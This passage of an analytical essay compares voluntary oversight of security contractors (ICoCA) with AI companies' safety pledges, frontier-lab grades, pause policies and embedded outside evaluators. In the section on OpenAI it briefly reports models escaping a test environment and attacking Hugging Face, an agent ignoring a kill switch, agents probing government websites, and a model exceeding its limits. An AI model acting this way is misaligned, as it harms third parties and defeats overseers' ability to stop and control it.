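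ICoCA's work with regulators also weakens the charge that the scheme pre-empts regulation. After an ICoCA workshop in Ghana in 2025, the police directorate that regulates security companies drafted a code of conduct, and ICoCA commented on the draft. Some companies in Uganda have sought certification because they expect it to become compulsory. In these countries the voluntary scheme seems to be helping produce rules, though possibly milder ones than legislators would have written without it.

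Expulsion is a serious threat only where clients insist on membership, as many do in Iraq. ICoCA has some financial reason to be lenient, because companies' dues and joining fees made up about 39 percent of its income in 2024. But governments provided more than half, and losing one average member would cost only about 4,000 francs, so in principle ICoCA can afford to be strict. Its published record shows only one expulsion for bad faith, compared with none for poor performance in Responsible Care's early years.

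No study appears to compare the conduct of ICoCA's members with that of similar companies outside it. Researchers could compare the companies guarding the Ugandan pipeline, all of which have to join ICoCA, with similar ones that guard other sites. Abuses by Wagner would make a misleading comparison, because Wagner sold combat, while the typical ICoCA member guards gates and convoys.

ICoCA is already collecting some of the necessary data. It has surveyed guards in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and South Africa about pay, hours and conditions, and plans to do the same in six more countries. If the surveys record whether a guard's employer belongs to ICoCA, they could show whether members treat their own staff better than non-members do, though not how those guards treat other people.

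## AI company pledges and the charge of safety-washing

ICoCA can expel a security company that breaks the Code, but usually nobody outside an AI company holds it accountable for breaking a safety pledge, because the company wrote the pledge, judges its own compliance and can change the terms. Critics call the result safety-washing, or presenting an AI company or its work as safer than its conduct or results show.

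### What the word covers

People working on AI ethics seem to have used the word "safety-washing" by 2018. Scholl (2022) proposed it as a counterpart to greenwashing in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He expected that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to exaggerate how much their projects contributed to it. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

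*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) applies the term "safety-washing" to the way companies present themselves. A company might adopt whichever theory of safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team that it shows to journalists but gives little power. People who worry about AI might then work for the company or invest in it, adding to the danger they wanted to reduce.

A commenter on Vaintrob's post objected that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Anyone can look up a factory's carbon emissions, but it is much harder to prove that an AI company has the wrong approach to safety, so the term "safety-washing" could be used to attack people who merely prefer another method. This is a good objection to calling a company's whole research programme safety-washing. It matters less when a company has promised something specific, such as an outside test before each release, because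 outsiders can check whether the test took place without agreeing on how much it helps.

### Benchmarks that track general ability

The word also has a narrower use in research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests of AI safety measure anything that tests of general ability don't. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. A model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single number could summarise most of the differences between models:

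capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

*B* is the table of test scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, scaled so that every test has the same average and spread. *PC*₁, the first principal component, is the set of weights on the 12 tests that makes the models' combined scores differ most. The resulting score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

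Scores on two popular tests of "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated closely with the capability ranking. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 0.82, and the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ranking models by the computing power used to train them gave almost the same results as ranking them by capability.

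A company that trains a bigger model and changes nothing else can therefore expect a better score on such a test, and can report the improvement as progress on alignment. The score would be accurate, as many Kimberley certificates are, but it would mislead anyone who thought the company had done extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues want researchers to aim for "differential safety progress", an improvement in safety beyond what greater ability brings by itself. Judging the laundering charge requires a similar comparison, between how a company behaves and how it would have behaved anyway.

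A test can still be useful when the correlation is high, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents, which benefits its users even if nobody worked on safety. The researchers acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good either. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date, although anyone could apply the method to newer models. More recently, *Safety Washing* (2026) used the term for evaluations that systematically overestimate how safe language models are, whether or not anybody meant to mislead.

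### Scoring the promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later checked by breaking the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looking for public evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024.

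OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Companies outside the Forum | 10 | 41% |

The first signatories' 24-point lead over those of September 2023 may have more to do with being large developers of advanced models, with staff to write safety reports, than with signing early. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the companies that signed in September.

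Wang and colleagues' scorecard gives a company zero whether it did nothing or did the work without publishing evidence, although only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score there as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, and the lower figure fits the individual scores it describes. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences, but at least one company met each of the three security indicators with public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

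Other scores are too high. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 companies passed by default because they had no models that produced either. All 16 got a point for having a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The 53 percent average could therefore be higher or lower than the share of promises that companies kept.

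The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Every company passed the indicator for reporting its models' capabilities, but companies advertise those anyway. The researchers suggest that the first signatories' practices were already closer to what the text required. They recommend that signatories of future commitments report their actions after six months, partly so that outsiders can see whether those actions differ from what the signatories would have done without signing.

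### Safety frameworks and the 2026 grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which set out what dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, found that five had published and updated such frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute told the other four to publish one. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), had signed the Seoul pledge.

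A published framework may still commit a company to little. The index found that the five frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release. For example, it said OpenAI's leaders could override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework | Preventing loss of control |
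|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell in seven months, and only Meta's rose. The Future of Life Institute calls the last column "existential safety" and found it the weakest area across the industry.

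The institute campaigns against catastrophic risk from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several graders share its concerns. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given higher marks. Here too, companies probably lost marks for not responding, since Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey and three of the four failed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to inspect and modify, since customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may explain some of Mistral's marks, but not its lack of a full safety framework.

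These objections concern the level of the grades more than the ranking. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, SaferAI also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second when it rated 12 companies' risk management in 2025, and it rated all of them weak or very weak.

The index concludes that safety rhetoric "outpaces revealed behavior", and that leaders' reassuring public statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how the companies do business and what they tell legislators. It doesn't measure whether anyone believed those statements, so the gap between words and conduct shows that the companies tried to gain trust, but not how much they gained.

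### Pledges to pause

Some of the strongest promises in the early frameworks were to stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause even if competitors did not, some by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The graders called this moving the goalposts. The four companies had also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

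Anthropic's case attracted particular attention because the company had built much of its reputation on caution. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for such a condition. A company that stops while its rivals go on building equally dangerous models loses money and influence and hardly makes the world safer. A pause should do the most good when the company has a clear lead, which is when the new policy still applies, because stopping then delays the most dangerous models and gives others time to prepare.

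But a company that is well ahead also loses the least by pausing. The promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise, so anyone who trusted it because it would stop regardless of its rivals was relying on a commitment that lasted only until the company changed its mind.

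One risk in club theory is that a sponsor earns a good reputation with a strict standard and then weakens the standard. Anthropic did weaken its standard, but it published the change, and the graders noticed. The Future of Life Institute told it to reverse the change and still ranked it first. Customers who follow such news could have adjusted their opinion within days, but those who remember only that Anthropic is the careful company may now give it more credit than its policy deserves. The number of such customers is unknown.

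An AI company can change its own pledge whenever it likes. The Kimberley Process has the opposite problem, because a single government can block a new definition of conflict diamonds. ICoCA's rule for amending the Code falls between the two.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page accord on what Trump calls "Super Intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee all of this.

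The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, reports that the accord's 308 words include no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety as they please, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI law, noted that the text doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Because the terms are so vague, a company could hardly break the accord or prove that it had kept it.

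*Incumbent Advantage* also argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord required no change in conduct, and the companies did not earn any trust they gained by signing. The article may overstate its case. The Future of Life Institute had given xAI failing grades in three of six areas, including governance, and no higher than a D in the others, so xAI might have had to do some work to keep even the accord's four vague promises.

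The companies' gains with President Trump are easier to see than their gains with the public. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said that they could monitor themselves without further regulation. This looks like pre-emption, and the experiments described earlier suggest that an industry is best able to pre-empt regulation when all its firms sign up, even to something shallow. But Trump had opposed such regulation long before the accord. KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that he repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI. He would probably have opposed new rules even without the accord, though it gave him a better argument.

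Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for laws requiring transparency and outside audits at all the leading American developers, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, so the companies had not simply been trying to avoid regulation. *Incumbent Advantage* suggests that they want to write the rules themselves. It notes that the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", and that smaller competitors would find those steps expensive. That is possible, but it would be a different offence from laundering, because a rule that suits large companies can still make them behave better.

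David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

### What OpenAI gave up

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs, research and customer products continued. In September the company paused training of its most capable models again. Press accounts differ on the reason. Tom's Hardware mentions an agent, a model that acts on its own, that failed to respond to a "kill switch", while the Associated Press points to agents that had probed American government websites. At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,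 which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

These decisions to leave a training run idle or cancel a release cost money, and a company that wanted only to look safe would have preferred to publish a blog post. They are the best evidence in the AI industry that safety talk sometimes affects what companies do.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's pledges caused the training pauses. A pledge to pause should take effect when a model approaches a danger threshold, before it does any harm. The pauses came after OpenAI's agents had done harm or broken their restrictions. They also came after the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI had weakened its pledge to pause, so the company paused more as its written pledge weakened. Incidents and the fear of more explain this sequence better than the pledges do.

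Fear of the law may also have contributed. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, disclosed an investigation of several AI companies, which *Incumbent Advantage* says had begun weeks earlier. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what one would expect from a working pledge, since the company found the fault in its own tests and held the model back. But customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company with no interest in safety might also have delayed it.

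The pledges could still have mattered in less visible ways. They gave OpenAI reasons to hire people who run such tests, and they gave its staff and critics a standard to cite, as the theory of aspirational talk predicts. An outside evaluator working inside the company could ask to see minutes of the meetings where OpenAI decided to pause, which might show whether anyone mentioned its framework.

What caused the pauses matters to the laundering charge because it affects how much credit OpenAI should get. If the incidents caused them, outsiders may trust the company a little more for reacting to trouble, but they have no reason to put more faith in its next pledge.

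### Evaluators inside the companies

A certificate differs from a pledge because someone outside the company can refuse or withdraw it. Companies prefer pledges. Most of the security companies that signed the Code never joined ICoCA. Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

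On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic permanently, with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full control over what they write, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

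Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already allowed outside review, giving the non-profit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from any exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The terms were different in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

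Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though both had endorsed editorial independence the month before. The companies worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

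The agreements that followed were better than those early demands, but some fell well short of the promises:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can make narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve it |
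| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within agreed limits | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment tests | Conclusions for the company and the public |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describe the terms for METR and SecureBio. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, also names METR and the company Goodfire.

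Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, although customer data and the design of the models remain off limits. OpenAI's critics are less satisfied. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee with something worrying to report might well keep it to himself.

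In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI denied this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

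OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators may ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the promise. If OpenAI comes to measure itself against the accord, which is weaker than Altman's promise, the accord will have lowered the standard for the company.

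He also credits the company with acting voluntarily. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* argues that political pressure forced it to act. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI must have negotiated the agreements before the lawsuit, but after the Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed.

### Who picks and pays

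Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An organisation that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and unlike a factory's auditor it can't easily find another client, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. Apollo's and Transluce's agreements with OpenAI last months or weeks, so OpenAI will soon be able to decline to renew them if it dislikes their work.

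Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But its first choice, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which is paid to help businesses and governments use AI and so benefits when they trust it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to develop this kind of evaluation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", and Anthropic admits in its announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators.

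Anthropic chose METR, but METR has the right to criticise redactions in public, which partly makes up for this. If Anthropic removes something important, METR can tell readers so without revealing it. Readers of ICoCA's summary of its North Mara investigation had no such help. But a report is not a certificate, and after a bad one the company can keep training and selling its models unless its board, a customer, a regulator or a court decides otherwise.

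An industry body might be able to refuse approval. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed it in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. That authority can bar a broker from the business. Without a similar power, the AI body would be more like Responsible Care in its early years.

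State law could also provide the missing outside check. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then cite the certificate in their defence if sued for harm. This would have been close to a hybrid certification scheme, with the same risk of adverse selection. If developers could choose among several certifiers, they would also have a reason to choose the most lenient. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state, which would have made bad auditors easier to hold to account but would not have changed who hires them.

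Illinois's requirement for outside audits, due to begin in 2028, would mean the companies it covers can't choose whether to be audited, so there would be no adverse selection among them. The reports still might not be honest. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and they were unreliable until the regulator took over choosing and paying the auditors.
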